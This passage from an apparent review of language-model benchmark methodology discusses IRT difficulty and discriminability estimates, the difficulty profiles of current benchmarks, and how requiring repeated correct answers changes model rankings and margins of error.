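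Switching to a better answer key changes the gap between the two largest models but does not always widen it. On SNLI, the gap grows from 4.2 points to 8.8. On MultiNLI, it shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.1, which is hardly more than chance would produce on about 1,600 items.

Madaan and colleagues also suggest comparing models' probabilities with the full distribution of human labels. The distance between the two was smaller for larger models and fell steadily during training. Nie and colleagues had found no such benefit from size among the models of 2020. Even the largest Llama model had room to improve, so this measure may continue to separate models after accuracy has levelled off.

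All these results are for base models from 2023 and 2024 that answered without reasoning first. Current models are much stronger, so the 70% limit on ANLI is probably out of date.

### Difficulty and discriminability in newer benchmarks

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, studied 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks in common use for language models. SQuAD, SNLI and MultiNLI are not among them. The respondents were eight strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and four much weaker ones. The team trained one neural network to give each model an ability and another to give each item the four parameters of the most flexible IRT curve. The averages for seven of the benchmarks are:

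| Benchmark | Difficulty (b) | Discriminability (a) | Ceiling (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| HellaSwag | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| MATH | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.71 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.50 |

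HellaSwag had some of the most headroom in 2021 but was later the second-easiest of the 11 benchmarks. Within individual benchmarks, very easy and very hard items tended to have low discriminability. The benchmark averages only partly follow this pattern, since Chinese SimpleQA is the second-hardest benchmark but has the third-highest average discriminability.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks lack hard items, because few items have a difficulty above 1 while the best models have abilities above 3. The ceilings weaken this argument. For an item with TheoremQA's average parameters, including its floor of 0.09, a model with an ability of 3 has a chance of

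0.09 + (0.50 − 0.09) / (1 + exp(−1.07 × (3 − 0.65))) = 0.47

of answering correctly. Such a model is far above the item's difficulty and still fails more than half the time. The fit has attributed these failures to a low ceiling instead of a high difficulty. Some of the items may be badly written, as the team suggests, but others may just be too hard for all 12 models.

### Why the two studies disagree

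In 2021, Vania and colleagues found nearly the opposite relationship. In every dataset except WinoGrande, most of the highly discriminating items were either very easy or very hard.

Items with unanimous answers cannot be the main cause of the 2021 pattern. They made up only 4% of the 2021 data, and 16 of the 29 datasets had none. Removing them hardly changed the datasets' discriminability, with a correlation of 0.972 between the two fits. They may matter more in the newer study, because 12 models all agree on an item far more often than 90 respondents do. Unanimous items have extreme difficulty values, and their answers place no upper limit on discriminability, so their discriminability depends on the network's starting values and training settings.

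The priors of the 2021 fit are a more likely cause. Suppose a respondent with an ability of 0 passes an item 98% of the time. A curve with difficulty b = −4 and discriminability a = 1 fits this as well as one with b = −2 and a = 2. The prior for difficulty, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, makes b = −4 about 400 times less plausible than b = −2. The prior for discriminability makes a = 2 only between about 3 and 50 times less plausible than a = 1, depending on its width. Together, the priors therefore make the steeper curve more plausible. The same applies to items that nearly everyone fails, so these priors can raise discriminability at both ends of the scale even without unanimous items. A much wider prior for difficulty might have avoided this, but the wide priors the team tried first led to failed fits.

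The choice of models explains much of the newer result. With eight strong models, four weak ones and few in between, an item gets a high discriminability if all the strong models pass it and all the weak ones fail. Its difficulty then falls between the two groups, away from the extremes. Zhou and colleagues' own selection experiment supports this explanation. When they scored the models on only the 400 most discriminating items, the scores varied widely with the weak models included, but the variance among the strong models alone was 0.0000, so these items could not rank the strong models.

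When 1,000 items were chosen by Fisher information, the resulting ranking of the strong models had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.38 for the 1,000 most discriminating items and 0.24 for the full set. There were at most eight strong models, so these differences reflect the order of only a few pairs of models. The team also chose the items using answers from the same models. The result still fits the theory, because Fisher information depends on the models' ability as well as on the items' discriminability.

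A dozen models may also be too few to estimate discriminability. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the one- and two-parameter versions of IRT on 25 benchmarks, using 12 models for most of them. Using a criterion that rewards a good fit but penalises every extra parameter, they found that the version without discriminability scored better on 21 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter fits were unreliable. Items can still differ in discriminability, and including it improved predictions of hidden answers for 161 systems on SQuAD 2.0. But a small response matrix often contains too little data to identify which items discriminate better, so neither pattern should guide the design of a benchmark until someone has fitted both sets of data with the same priors and many more models.

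### Difficulty profiles of current benchmarks

Sun and colleagues therefore describe each benchmark only by the distribution of its items' difficulty, rescaled so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science, logic, medicine, instruction following and agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools.

A benchmark score averages over these positions, so the score on a benchmark with mostly easy items mostly reflects how models do on those items. The team measured how far the items would have to move, on average, to be spread evenly from 0 to 1. This distance was at least 0.10 for ten of the 25 benchmarks. It was 0.178 for ScienceQA, 0.164 for MATH-500 (a sample of MATH), and 0.080 for GPQA Diamond.

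This distance limits how much the gap between two models can depend on the test's mix of difficulties. Suppose the gap changes by at most one percentage point when difficulty changes by 0.01. Then the gap on MATH-500 differs by at most 16.4 points from the gap on a test with evenly spread difficulty. A model that leads by more than that on the evenly spread test must also lead on MATH-500, but a smaller lead could be reversed.

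An even spread of item difficulty is only a default for when nobody has said what the benchmark is for. How even the spread is also depends on the scale, because one unusually hard item pushes all the others towards 0. In a test on eight mathematics benchmarks, researchers dropped items to make the spread more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the average ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, but about 60% of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

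The second measure is the widest stretch of difficulty that contains no items. If a model improves only within such a gap, its expected score does not change, so repeating the test will not reveal the improvement. In eight benchmarks, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the five widest gaps together covered half the range.

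AIME24's wide gaps in difficulty are almost entirely a result of its small size. If 28 items fell at random between the easiest and the hardest, the five widest gaps would cover about 46% of the range on average. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is more unusual because its widest gap covers 16.5% of the range, while random placement would give about 3.5%. The practical danger of such gaps is still uncertain, because the fitted one-parameter curves assume that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. An improvement confined to one gap would contradict the curves used to find the gap.

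### What one answer per item hides

To estimate difficulty, Sun and colleagues asked models each question up to 32 times on the smallest mathematics sets, and at least four times on everything except the agentic tasks. Most response matrices record only one answer per model for each item. A model that always passes 90% of the items and always fails the rest has the same expected accuracy as a model with a 90% chance on every item. If a model must answer an item correctly four times in a row to pass it, the first model still passes 90% of the items, but the second is expected to pass only about 66% (0.9⁴).

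Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference for 18 current models. Their 544 questions are easy for people and form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. They asked each model every question six times and estimated the chance that four tries would all be correct. If five of the six answers are correct, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so the estimate is 1/3. Multiplying the estimates for a family's four questions gives the estimated chance of answering correctly all 16 times.

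The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they passed an average of only 86% of families under the stricter rule. The table gives 95% margins of error for five of the 18 models:

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% ± 1.5 | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% ± 1.5 | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% ± 2.2 | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
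| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% ± 2.6 | 63.0% ± 7.6 |

The stricter rule spreads the models' scores further apart, but it also widens the margins of error. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 to 29.4 points, or from about 2.2 to 3.4 times the combined margin of error. The difference between the top two models grows from 0.5 to 5.5 points, which is still within the margin of error.

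Gemini 4 Neon passed 86% of families. If its errors were spread evenly over all questions and tries, it would have passed only 59% (0.968¹⁶), so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes passed.

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a model always fails a question or fails it only some of the time. In item response theory (IRT), a question that the model gets right about half the time has a difficulty close to the model's ability, so it provides a lot of information about that ability. If the model always fails, the question is much too hard for it or has a wrong answer key. Repeated tries can therefore show which questions are at the right level for a model, even when its accuracy is close to 100%.

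Testing only one form of a question also hides how much small changes to it affect models' answers. In one family of variants of a spatial-reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 errors. The number of people who solved the original question did not predict such failures. Models were right on 89% of tries when all four human testers had solved the original, and on 93% when only three had.

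These rates do not carry over to SQuAD or MultiNLI. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They also removed 115 of 251 families in a final check for ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems and unfaithful variants. Without a similar check, the stricter rule would be hard to interpret on MultiNLI. On an item where people split evenly between entailment and neutral, a model that alternates between the two labels would match them well but almost never give the gold label four times in a row.
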